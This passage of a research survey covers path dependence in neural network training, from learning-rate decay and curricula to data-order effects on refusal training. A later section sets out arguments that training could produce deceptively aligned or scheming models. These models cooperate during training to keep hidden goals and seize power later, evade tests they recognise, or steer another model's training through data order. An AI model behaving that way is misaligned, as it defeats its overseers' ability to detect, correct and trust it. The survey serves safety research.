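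Yano and colleagues think sharpness is the cause. They measured it as the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and it was two to three times as high in decayed models. Across the schedules for the 1-billion-weight model, higher sharpness went with lower scores after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71). But with only seven schedules, a correlation that strong would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

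A direct test of whether learning-rate decay raises sharpness was inconclusive. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), researchers continued pretraining SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, for 2,000 steps with and without decay. They concluded that 2,000 steps were probably too few to track sharpness reliably, and that a change in the training data might have distorted the result.

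Long-trained models also adapt less well for reasons other than learning-rate decay. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) tests how well checkpoints of OLMo 2 learn a new embedding table, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token. With the same training budget, later checkpoints ended with a higher loss, even though the learning rate fell by less than 4% over that stretch of pretraining. This is partly because the table's values grow during pretraining, so the same learning rate makes a smaller relative change. A developer can correct for this by raising the learning rate in proportion, so some apparent loss of adaptability may only reflect a poorly chosen learning rate.

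In their main comparison, Yano and colleagues tested instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness after fine-tuning. Whether a decayed model also learns less reliably to refuse harmful requests is an open question.

### Changing regularisation during a run

Researchers have also tested directly whether earlier values of a model's regularisation settings have a lasting effect on it. *Scalable Gradient-Based Tuning of Continuous Regularization Hyperparameters* (Luketina, Berglund and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that adjusts these settings while a network trains. Each weight update reduces the loss on the training data. The method then adjusts the strength of a weight penalty, or of random noise added to the network, in the direction that would have made the last weight update lower the loss more on separate validation data.

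To test for hysteresis, Luketina and colleagues trained a new network with its settings fixed from the start at the final values from a tuned run. If only the final settings mattered, both networks should have had about the same test error. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the two errors were strongly correlated, but the new network usually did somewhat better. The improvement was largest on CIFAR-10.

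Random variation alone would not consistently favour the new networks, so the earlier settings probably had an effect, but it may not have been permanent. The tuned network spent only part of its run at or near the final values, while the new one spent its whole run there. Continuing the tuned run with its settings fixed would have shown whether the difference faded.

In *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames*, the researchers switched the regularisation setting, γ, halfway through training the flame-reconstruction network and found no hysteresis. This setting controls how strongly the loss favours smooth temperature and water-vapour fields.

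The task may explain why the flame comparison found no lasting difference. With only 32 laser beams, many different flames would fit the measurements, and the smoothness penalty selects among them. Once γ reaches its final value, the loss therefore limits how much the earlier values can still affect the result. In an image classifier, many solutions can fit the training pictures equally well even with regularisation, so the early settings can have more influence on which one the network reaches. However, the flame comparison tracked only measurement error and smoothness, and networks that match on both could still reconstruct some details differently. Pollanen's test of DPO, which also changed a setting partway through training, did find a lasting difference, although the two paths had unequal amounts of training.

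## Curricula that end in the same data mixture

A curriculum is a planned change in the order or mixture of data during training, usually from easy examples to hard ones. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues reported that putting easy examples first could help neural networks learn faster and generalise better. If a curriculum ends in the same mixture that an ordinary run uses throughout, a lasting difference between the two models must come from their training history.

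### Little effect in image classifiers

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored every picture for difficulty, then started training on part of the data and added the rest over time. They tried 180 schedules for adding data and ran each one with the easiest pictures first, with the hardest first and in random order.

Many of these 540 curricula beat the average ordinary run, but with so many attempts some would do so by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained 540 ordinary networks and compared the curricula with the best results from those. No curriculum did significantly better, and random order worked as well as easiest-first.

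Easiest-first curricula did help in two conditions. When training lasted only a tenth or a fiftieth of the usual 17,600 steps, easiest-first improved accuracy and hardest-first did not. Easiest-first also helped by a large margin when 20% to 80% of the labels were scrambled. But the best curricula at 20% and 60% noise never showed the network the mislabelled pictures, so that benefit came from leaving out bad data.

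Even without noise, these curricula change how often a network sees each picture. Suppose a network trains for as many steps as 100 ordinary passes through the data, using only the easiest fifth of the pictures for the first 80% of the steps and all of them after that. It sees each picture in the easiest fifth about 420 times and each of the others about 20 times.

Training on the easiest examples first may make little difference because networks already learn in roughly that order. Wu and colleagues found that similar architectures learned the same images early and the same ones late, regardless of the random seed. Showing easy images first didn't change this order, but showing hard ones first did.

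### Data order in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see each piece of text only once, so researchers can reorder the text without changing how often the model sees it. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained versions with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They cut the text into fixed samples and sorted them by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, or verb variety.

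Judging by statistics of their weights, models went through the same sequence of learning phases whatever the order of the training data. Random order gave noisier gradients in the smallest models, but the difference was smaller in models with 410 million weights. In a small model, reversing the verb-based order removed much of the accuracy advantage that order had given, so the direction of sorting mattered.

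Sorting also changed the mix of sources over the course of training. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more computer code near the start and more general web text near the end. A sorted run and a shuffled run therefore end on different text, and a difference between the finished models may only reflect what they were trained on last.

The experiments by Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* also have this problem, but they suggest why earlier curricula gave weak results. The team trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, sorted from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling when the learning rate was constant, but most of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell during training. Their standard schedule lowered the rate from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the same gradient moved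 the weights 300 times less by the end, when the model saw the best text.

With sorted data, a gentler decay and averaging the last few checkpoints raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled data with ordinary decay. Because the learning rate and averaging changed along with the order, order accounts for only part of the gain. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a later model that uses the same combination of sorted data, a constant learning rate and averaging.

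The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Adding more curated text in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then fell quickly, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule, where the rate was already low. The runs with added curated text also saw more of it in total, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

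*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports a cleaner test, with ten runs that each placed the same high-quality code data in a different tenth of training. The final loss on code depended on the position, and the best position was not always the end. When the learning rate dropped sharply partway through training, the best position was just before the drop. Nine of the ten runs finished on ordinary data, so the differences among those nine are a case of path dependence, although only in loss.

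Other studies also report gains from order. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), trained more than 200 models with several curricula. Under some curricula, models performed best before they reached the hardest text, so the gain might have come from leaving that text out. To check, the researchers took only the text used up to the best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These beat models trained in the ordinary way on all the text but did worse than models that had seen the same text in order, so both selection and order helped.

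*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports that sorting text by its estimated influence on the model beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one architecture and 4.62 for another. The mix of sources stayed fairly constant over these runs, so it probably doesn't explain the gains. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) reports average gains in models with up to 1.7 billion weights. But the first study's figures are its largest gains, and some of the second study's comparisons use the best of several configurations. Wu and colleagues showed that picking the best of many curricula can make an ineffective method look useful.

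The effect of order can be much larger in fine-tuning. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) compares three orders for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The model scored 55.8 on one mathematics test when training began with the examples it found least predictable, 39.5 with random order and 24.3 with the most predictable first. These runs also finished on different examples, so the examples seen most recently could explain much of the difference.

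### Two copying tasks

The experiments so far measured loss or ability. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a curriculum also changes the effect of later refusal training. They used a two-layer transformer, small enough for them to trace how it worked.

The model sees four solved examples and then a new string of five symbols. The answer is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task and its last symbol in the copy-last task. For "kqzbn", these are "k" and "n". The input doesn't include the task's name, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

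In the balanced group, each task made up half of the data throughout. In the imbalanced group, 90% of the data came from the copy-last task for the first 10 epochs. That share then fell steadily to 50% by epoch 90 and stayed there for the last 30 epochs. Both groups finished with the same mixture, and their other settings were also the same.

All 100 imbalanced models reached at least 90% accuracy on new strings, but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones did. The other 78 in effect guessed between the first and last symbols, which gives 50% accuracy. Their training loss kept falling because they were memorising the 20,000 training sequences.

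The imbalanced models learned the tasks one after the other. A model that always copies the last symbol is right 90% of the time at first, and can then learn when to do something else. At 50:50, neither simple rule has an advantage.

### Shared and separate circuits

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. To see which parts the models needed, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average over the test inputs. This removes the variation in the block's output from one input to another. For the balanced group, they analysed only models that had learned both tasks.

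| Accuracy without second-layer attention | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced models | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced models | 2.06% | 99.1% |

The balanced models needed this block for both tasks, and without it they did about as well as guessing between the two symbols. The imbalanced models needed it only for copy-first. Without it, they seem to have followed the rule they had learned first, copying the last symbol, regardless of what the examples showed.

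Bruijns and colleagues also changed the labels in the solved examples to indicate the wrong task, then restored the original signal to one component at a time. In balanced models, restoring the "key" input to second-layer attention, which helps determine which positions the layer attends to, recovered over 99% of the lost accuracy on both tasks. Restoring the feed-forward input recovered almost none.

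In imbalanced models, the keys recovered 81% and the feed-forward input 55% for copy-first, compared with 39% and 89% for copy-last. The two tasks therefore had different main routes, but the routes overlapped and varied considerably between seeds.

### Why refusal training spills over

Bruijns and colleagues next fine-tuned each model to output a refusal token on one task while continuing to answer the other. The task to be refused made up 90% of the fine-tuning data. The imbalanced models learned to refuse that task and rarely refused the other. The balanced models refused both tasks early in fine-tuning, but later recovered their accuracy on the task they were meant to keep answering.

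A simple calculation shows how shared representations can cause this. Suppose the refusal score is the dot product of a list of weights r with the model's internal activity h. One training step that raises the score on the refused task adds a multiple of h_refused to r. On the kept task, the score then changes by

step size × (h_refused · h_kept)

The refusal score rises almost as much on the kept task if the two patterns of activity point in nearly the same direction, and does not change if they are at right angles. Bruijns and colleagues measured the patterns at the start of refusal training and found that they were nearly parallel in balanced models and nearly at right angles in imbalanced ones.

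The calculation leaves out changes inside the network. The researchers found that refusals in the fine-tuned models depended on the same second-layer components as the original tasks had. In balanced models, these components were the shared attention route, so refusal training on one task also affected the other.

### Is order the cause?

The two groups differed in their total exposure to each task as well as in order, because the imbalanced group saw the tasks in a ratio of about 67:33 averaged over all 120 epochs.

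In a control reported in the appendices, Bruijns and colleagues trained five models at a constant 85:15 mixture and five at 15:85. All ten learned both tasks, though more slowly than with the changing mixture, and refusal training again caused little spillover. An uneven mixture was therefore enough without a curriculum.

Bruijns and colleagues call the constant mixture an implicit curriculum because the model still learns the common task before the rare one. That is plausible, but it implies that the order of learning is the cause and that ordering the data is only one way to control it. The main experiment is still an example of path dependence, because both groups trained with the same final settings for 30 epochs, or about 9,400 steps. But it can't separate the effects of order and total exposure. A better test would move from 90:10 to 10:90 and finish at 50:50, which would give both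 tasks equal exposure overall.

Starting with mostly copy-first data worked just as well, with all 30 models learning both tasks, so the result does not depend on which task comes first. Memorising a fixed training set also cannot be why balanced training failed. When models saw new sequences in every epoch, none of the 20 balanced models learned both tasks within 120 epochs, compared with 19 of the 20 imbalanced ones.

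The refusal comparison has a selection problem because it includes all 100 imbalanced models but only the 22 balanced models that succeeded. Those 22 may not be typical of what balanced training would produce if it worked reliably. Runs with other learning rates, batch sizes and network widths help address this problem. In those runs, balanced training sometimes produced specialised components, and the models with these components also had less spillover.

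Across all the two-layer runs, more specialisation went with less spillover (a correlation of −0.70). In four-layer networks the correlation was only −0.21, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation in spillover. Separate circuits may therefore be a much weaker predictor of spillover in larger models.

### Rules and violations in a synthetic language

In a further experiment, Bruijns and colleagues kept total exposure equal. They trained a four-layer transformer on short descriptions of people, with details such as name, job and pet. Five rules linked these details. One required anyone named Alice to be a builder. Some training sentences broke the rules.

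In the imbalanced group, the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% over 800 epochs. In the balanced group it stayed at 40%, so the average share was the same in both groups. Both groups then trained for 200 epochs on sentences that broke no rules.

After this clean phase, models in both groups rarely broke the rules when they generated sentences freely. The researchers then triggered one rule in each prompt and asked for the detail that rule determined, such as Alice's job. On these prompts, the imbalanced models assigned significantly less probability to rule-breaking answers.

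The most informative control reversed the imbalanced schedule, so that violations fell from 80% to 5%. Just before the clean phase, these models followed the rules better than models trained on the original schedule, as expected, because their recent data contained fewer violations. After the clean phase, they followed the rules less well than the original-schedule models, and no better than models that had seen 80% violations throughout pretraining. The original-schedule models did about as well as models that had seen only 5% violations throughout.

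This is stronger evidence for an effect of order than the copying experiment provided, because the schedules had equal total exposure and the same final phase. The advantage of seeing mostly rule-following text first also appeared with larger training sets and up to 40 rules. It may come from the first layer, whose attention weights settled earliest in training. When the researchers blocked first-layer attention to the word that triggered a rule, violations rose more in the imbalanced models than in the balanced ones.

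Bruijns and colleagues did not test whether more than 200 clean epochs would close the gap. Their rules were arbitrary pairings that a small model saw many times, so the result is only indirect evidence about real safety text.

### Repeating one order in every epoch

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) kept the examples the same and changed only their order within each epoch. A two-layer transformer learned addition modulo 9,973, where sums start again from zero at 9,973. It trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, for up to 5,000 epochs.

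| Order of the examples | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same order every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| New random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by answer, same order every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Order can matter because each step changes the point at which the program computes the next gradient. If the model trains on batch A and then on batch B, the gradient for B is approximately

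gradient of B at the old weights − learning rate × curvature of B × gradient of A

Suppose a single weight starts at 2, batch A has the loss ½(w − 1)², batch B has the loss 1.5w², and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 1.33, while training on B and then A takes it to 1.36. Such differences tend to cancel when the data is reshuffled every epoch, but they can add up if the same order repeats.

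The trained models' internal structure supports this account. Networks often solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves. In all six seeds LeDoux tried with the sorted order, the strongest wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded up. The 99 came from the sorting rule, so the models picked up a pattern from the order of the examples. LeDoux also estimates that order accounts for 83% to 89% of the gradient's size in each epoch, but this figure was similar in all four conditions, so it does not explain why only two succeeded.

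This experiment is one researcher's work on a toy problem, but LeDoux has published the code, data and weights, and reproducing the main result takes less than 36 hours on one graphics processor. The gap is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, although the reshuffled condition had only one seed. The two successful orders had six seeds each. All six generalised with the fixed random order, and five did with the sorted order.

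The experiment does not show that an early order has a lasting effect, because the orders differed until the end of training. Fixing the order also fixed which examples shared a batch, and LeDoux did not separate the two effects. The task was also unusually favourable. As LeDoux notes, almost any fixed order of the numbers contains some wave pattern useful for modular addition, which is unlikely to hold for most tasks.

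The advantage was far smaller when data were plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, models learned the task with or without reshuffling. With strong weight decay, they took an average of 230 epochs with the fixed random order and 253 with reshuffling. With weak weight decay, they took 1,206 and 1,776. This fits the finding by Das and colleagues that weight decay reduces the influence of a network's starting point.

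LeDoux also argues that Wu and colleagues may have found so little benefit from curricula because their networks saw examples in a new random order within each stage instead of a fixed order. But most language-model pretraining goes through the text only once, so no order repeats from one epoch to the next. The result is more relevant to fine-tuning, where developers often train on a small data set several times.

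LeDoux also warns that a model choosing the order of another model's training data could influence what the second model learns, and that checking the individual examples would not reveal this. The experiment shows that order can shape a small network's representation of numbers, but did not test whether order can produce a chosen behaviour, such as refusing a particular kind of request.

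## The argument that training history decides whether a model is deceptive

Some AI safety researchers think that training history could determine both how a model behaves and why. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. For example, it might cooperate so that training doesn't change its goals before it can act on them freely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this "scheming" when the model aims to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A dishonest answer does not always count as deceptive alignment, since a language model can reproduce a common programming mistake it could have avoided without having any further goal.

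A deceptive model and an aligned one can produce the same outputs during training, so the loss cannot distinguish them. The same underspecification let BERT models with equal scores handle grammar differently. Whether a developer gets the deceptive model or the aligned one therefore depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

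Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, asked in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) what this bias would favour if training history mattered greatly, and what it would favour if history hardly mattered. Both cases assume training so varied that only a model that fully understands what the developers want can do well. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right-hand edge of the screen because the gold coin was always there. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and Hubinger imagines developers making every correction of this kind. Three types of model would still pass:

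- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and cooperates for the sake of that goal.

### If history matters greatly

In this case, the likely outcome is the one that training can reach by a short series of steps, each of which improves performance. Hubinger argues as follows:

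1. Early in training, the model picks up proxies, rough goals that usually go together with reward, such as heading right. It also begins to learn how the world works.
2. Training improves the proxies and the knowledge side by side, because extra work on either one brings diminishing returns.
3. The model therefore learns that it is in training, and what training rewards, while its proxies are still imperfect.
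4. It now knows more about the intended goal than its proxies reflect. Any change that connects its behaviour to this knowledge improves performance.
5. The easiest such change is to make the proxies long-term. A model that wants coins for ever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now and collect coins later.
6. After that, the model performs equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so training no longer corrects the goal.

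Internal alignment would require the proxies to become perfect before step 3. Deception would then bring no improvement, and the good goal would be stable. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for any complicated goal. Corrigible alignment is easier to reach, but the model's goal has to point at exactly the right part of its knowledge, and every near miss lowers performance. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if the duckling sees a person first. Hubinger concludes that deception is the most likely of the three.

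The fourth step is open to doubt. In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk objects that a model's understanding of the intended goal would probably improve because the model was already using that understanding to choose actions. In that case, the goal the model understands and the goal it pursues would not differ much.

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton also gives the order of events a large role but reaches the opposite conclusion. A deceptive model needs long-term goals, an understanding of the intended goal and awareness of being in training, and Wheaton thinks pretraining is unlikely to produce all of these. If a model understands the intended goal before it has long-term goals of its own, later training could lead it to adopt the intended goal directly.

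### If history matters little

When path dependence is low, every run ends at much the same solution, so the question is which solution training favours overall. Hubinger considers two biases, one towards simple models and one towards fast ones.

To compare how simple the models are, he divides a model's description into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. All three types need about the same knowledge and planning, so they differ in the goal. An internally aligned model has to store the whole intended goal, and a corrigible model has to store a correct pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including one with a very short description, and that description doesn't get longer when developers want something more complicated.

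Suppose each extra bit of description halves a model's probability. If the simplest aligned goal takes 40 bits and the simplest deceptive one takes 30, the deceptive goal is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Hubinger does not claim to know the real gap, but he thinks developers might overcome a gap of 10 bits with modest changes to training, whereas a gap of 10,000 bits would require a fundamentally different process.

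A preference for speed counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to work out that cooperation serves its goal. But Hubinger doubts that developers could strongly favour speed without making models perform worse. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the worst test loss. He concludes that simplicity would outweigh speed and that training would again favour deception.

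Kirk also disputes the simplicity argument. To appear aligned, a deceptive model must represent what training rewards. An aligned model could specify its goal with just a short reference to that same representation. Carlsmith likewise points out that both kinds of model need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, and guesses that the disadvantage of a deceptive model's extra reasoning outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal.

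Hubinger expects deception in both cases, so in his argument training history affects the remedy, not whether a model becomes deceptive. If history matters greatly, developers could inspect and correct a model's proxies before it becomes deceptive. If history matters little, later training would undo such corrections, and developers would have to change the bias itself. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that history matters little.

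He roughly estimated a 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would produce deceptive alignment if developers scaled it up indefinitely, and a 70% chance for language modelling. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained with the standard methods of 2023. These are personal judgements about different systems.

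### Eight properties under one name

*Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, which Hubinger wrote with Vivek Hebbar, divides path dependence into eight properties. A circuit here is a group of network components that together carry out a task.

| Property | Consequence for developers if it holds |
|---|---|
| Runs with different seeds end differently | Testing one model is a poor guide to the next |
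| Small changes to the recipe change the result | Laboratories have to copy a recipe very exactly |
| Models fall into distinct clusters | There are a few types of model to tell apart, not a continuous range |
| Models stay in their cluster during training | A weak correction fades, but a strong one lasts |
| The model at mid-training predicts the final one | Early safety checks remain valid |
| Early interventions have lasting effects | Developers can shape a model while it is still simple |
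| Early circuits survive | Whatever the model learns first influences the rest |
| No fixed rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", predicts the outcome | Developers have to follow the order of learning step by step |

Hebbar and Hubinger group these properties because they suspect the properties occur together, but they acknowledge having no proof. There are already signs that one can occur without another. After fine-tuning, BERT models fell into two clusters, whereas RoBERTa models had barriers of similar size between them but no clear clusters.

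A commenter on the post trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network's boundary between the two classes still showed the effect after at least 5,000 more steps. The commenter argues that nearly all random starts could lead to one outcome while a simple early change leads to another. A second commenter accepts this but would not call it path dependence, because history makes no difference in ordinary runs. If ten seeds give the same result, a developer has evidence about what an eleventh would do, but not about what would happen under a recipe with a different early stage.

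### Early checks or reproducible results

Strong path dependence would help a developer who can examine a model's goals at mid-training but not at the end, when the model may be too complex to understand. A mid-training check stays valid if early circuits survive, but otherwise a model can pass it and then change. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a case in which a new component forms late in training and destroys two earlier ones, along with any safety property that depended on them.

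The same persistence makes results harder to reproduce. A second laboratory that follows the same training procedure with slightly different code might get a model with different goals, so the first laboratory's safety tests would not apply to it. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that this would matter less if alignment and capability were closely linked, because a misaligned copy would then be visibly less capable. The BERT experiment gives some reason to doubt that such differences would be visible, because models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary sentences differed widely on unfamiliar ones.

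The trade-off may be avoidable. Predicting a finished model from its half-trained version is different from predicting one run from another, and Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether making one easier makes the other harder. If a safety property formed early in every run and then survived, developers could check for it early and reproduce it in other runs.

Kirk also questions whether machine learning as a whole has either high or low path dependence. Some training processes may have much more than others, and developers could choose between them. Hubinger agreed in a reply. The experiments by Das and colleagues fit this view, since the scale of the initial weights mattered greatly under some training recipes and not at all under others.

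Kirk adds that low path dependence is the harder claim to establish, because it requires two models to be equivalent on practically all inputs. Another commenter expects the safety-relevant effects to come mainly from models that influence their own training data, as in reinforcement learning.

### Induction heads form in every run

Induction heads, a well-studied component of transformers, form very reliably. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will come next again. Once a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

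Induction heads form during a short phase in which the model also becomes much better at using earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that this phase did not coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay, and that it developed in the same way in some small models trained on a different dataset. Neel Nanda, who worked on the research, counts the result as evidence against path dependence because the heads appeared at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. He has also found that the timing depends heavily on how the model encodes token positions.

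This is good evidence that training can repeatedly produce the same circuit. But induction heads are useful on almost any text, so training strongly favors them in every model. A deceptive goal and an honest one would, by assumption, earn the same reward. The fact that induction heads form reliably is therefore little help in predicting which of the two goals a model would learn.

### Training as random sampling

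The most systematic evidence for low path dependence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They compared ordinary training with an imaginary procedure that draws random weights over and over until a network happens to fit the training data. This procedure has no history, because no draw depends on the one before. The probability that it ends with function f, given training set S, is

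P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every function that fits the data. P(f) is the chance that random weights produce f, and P(S) is the chance that they produce any function that fits.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. They identified each network's function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions. Networks with random weights would almost never fit the training data, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, to estimate how likely each function would be among the random networks that did fit.

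The two procedures agreed closely. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the training results and 99.96% of the random draws. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random draws. Other optimizers, networks and datasets gave broadly similar results, with small differences that depended on settings such as batch size.

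Hubinger cites this research as evidence for low path dependence and the variation between BERT models as evidence for high path dependence. Carlsmith points out that the two findings are compatible. Suppose three functions fit the data, and random weights produce them with probabilities 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. Among draws that fit, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training worked like this, ten seeds would give several different models, even though the order of learning had no effect on the result.

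The experiment does not settle what would happen to a model's goals. The tasks had two possible answers, and the test images resembled the training images. A factor of ten is also large for a rare outcome, since it could raise a function's chance from 1% under random sampling to 10% under training. Mingard and colleagues also did not change the data or settings partway through a run. When Li and colleagues did so, the early learning rate, which would have no effect on random sampling, affected how far a network relied on a shortcut.

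Sampling would not guarantee a good outcome either. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from Bayesian statistics to show that a simple, misaligned solution can beat a more accurate, aligned one. With n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

(λ_aligned − λ_simple) × log n − n × (loss_simple − loss_aligned)

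where λ measures a solution's complexity. Suppose the difference in λ is 10 and the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 92 and the second 10, so the simple solution is far more likely. With a million examples, the terms are 138 and 1,000, and the aligned solution wins. But a deceptive model may have no higher loss at all. The second term is then zero, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for whichever solution is simpler. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, the solutions that training finds are not necessarily the most probable ones in this sense.

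### Whether training can reach a deceptive goal in small steps

Carlsmith separates three questions that the term "path dependence" tends to merge: whether a different random start would change the result, whether a slightly different training process would change it, and whether it matters that training has to build a model step by step. The third can have a different answer from the other two. Every run might end in the same place, but only because no series of small improvements leads anywhere else. A similar constraint may explain why animals did not evolve wheels.

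Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter, and that this makes scheming more likely. He expects a direct comparison between models to favour those that do not scheme, because they avoid the extra reasoning. A schemer would most likely arise if training came upon a suitable goal early and then got stuck there. Unlike Hubinger, he thinks the likelihood of deception depends on how much training history matters.

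He describes two routes to scheming. In the first, the model happens to acquire an ambitious long-term goal and starts scheming once it understands its situation. Developers could try to train such goals away before that point, but a model pretrained on large amounts of text may already be close to understanding that it is in training. In the second, the model has a harmless but imperfect goal, and training turns it into a schemer because that is the smallest change that earns full reward.

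The second route faces the problem that making a model's goals slightly longer-term may not increase its reward. Suppose s measures how well a model understands its training and g how far ahead its goals reach. If the extra reward from playing along with training is s × g, its slope with respect to g is s. A model that understands nothing about training gains nothing from longer-term goals, but once s is positive, each small increase in g raises the reward. Hubinger's fifth step requires this kind of slope. If the reward instead stays flat until g passes some threshold, the slope below the threshold is zero, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection but does not rule out a smooth path.

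Even with a smooth path, the nearest goal that earns full reward might not be a scheming one. Carlsmith discusses this in a section also published separately as *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*. But many goals could motivate scheming, which raises the chance that one of them is nearest. For example, if 100 scheming goals and 10 others lay at random, independent distances from the model's current goal, the nearest would be a scheming goal ten times out of eleven.

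But the distances may not be independent. If the current goal covers only the present task, every scheming goal requires the model to care about what happens afterwards, which could put them all further away. Training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal. And if its motives are many tangled habits instead of one separate goal, redirecting all of them towards a distant aim could take a lot of change. Carlsmith still finds the two routes together fairly worrying.

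### What would count as evidence

Several steps in these arguments are empirical, though nobody has tested them on the kind of model they describe.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model understands its training before its goals settle | Checkpoints with accurate knowledge of training whose goals still change later | Goals that stay the same from an earlier checkpoint onwards |
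| Small steps towards long-term goals increase reward | Reward that rises steadily as the goals reach further ahead | Reward that stays flat until a complete plan is in place |
| A deceptive goal is stable once it has formed | A deliberately implanted goal that survives long further training | A goal that drifts or disappears |
| Simplicity favours deception | Deception that becomes more common as the intended goal gets more complex | No such trend |
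| Training works like random sampling | The same mix of models after deliberately different early stages | Mixes that differ consistently across many seeds |

The stability claim is less secure than Hubinger's sixth step suggests. Carlsmith notes that if a deceptive model performs equally well whatever its goal is, the reward does not keep that goal fixed, and regularisation could change it.

Grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns a rule that generalises, can be read as evidence for or against path dependence. Hubinger cites it as evidence that path dependence is low, because networks trained on arithmetic end up with the correct algorithm whatever they did before. Carlsmith replies that having to build an algorithm in stages could still determine which one they reach. For example, LeDoux's modular-addition networks kept a trace of the order of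 their training data.

A better test is to train networks on the same task by different routes and compare the results. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract, describes such a comparison on modular addition, handwritten digits and a physics problem, each learned both by grokking and by steady improvement.

A direct test of whether order affects deception would give two groups of models the same documents about AI training and the same training towards a goal, but in opposite orders, followed by an identical final stage. If history decides the outcome, the groups should differ by more than models that differ only in their random seed. The result would be hard to measure, because a deceptive model would try to pass any test it recognised. Hubinger suggests honeypots, situations where a model wrongly believes it could misbehave without consequences. He expects them to catch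 some early deceptive models but to stop working as models get better at recognising them. Finding deception in only one group would therefore be informative, while finding none in either would be much weaker evidence that order made no difference.

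## Repeating a pretraining run and comparing what the models refuse

Refusals are much easier to measure than hidden goals, because researchers can send the same harmful requests to many models and record which requests each one refuses. If they pretrain a model again on the same data and repeat its safety training, they can see how closely the new model's refusals match the original's. The result also gives a baseline for judging the effects of deliberate changes to training history.

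### 150 models from 25 data recipes

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues made this comparison with language models of 1 billion weights. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text and the choices made in filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing sources. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three runs of 100 billion tokens that differ only in their seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order.

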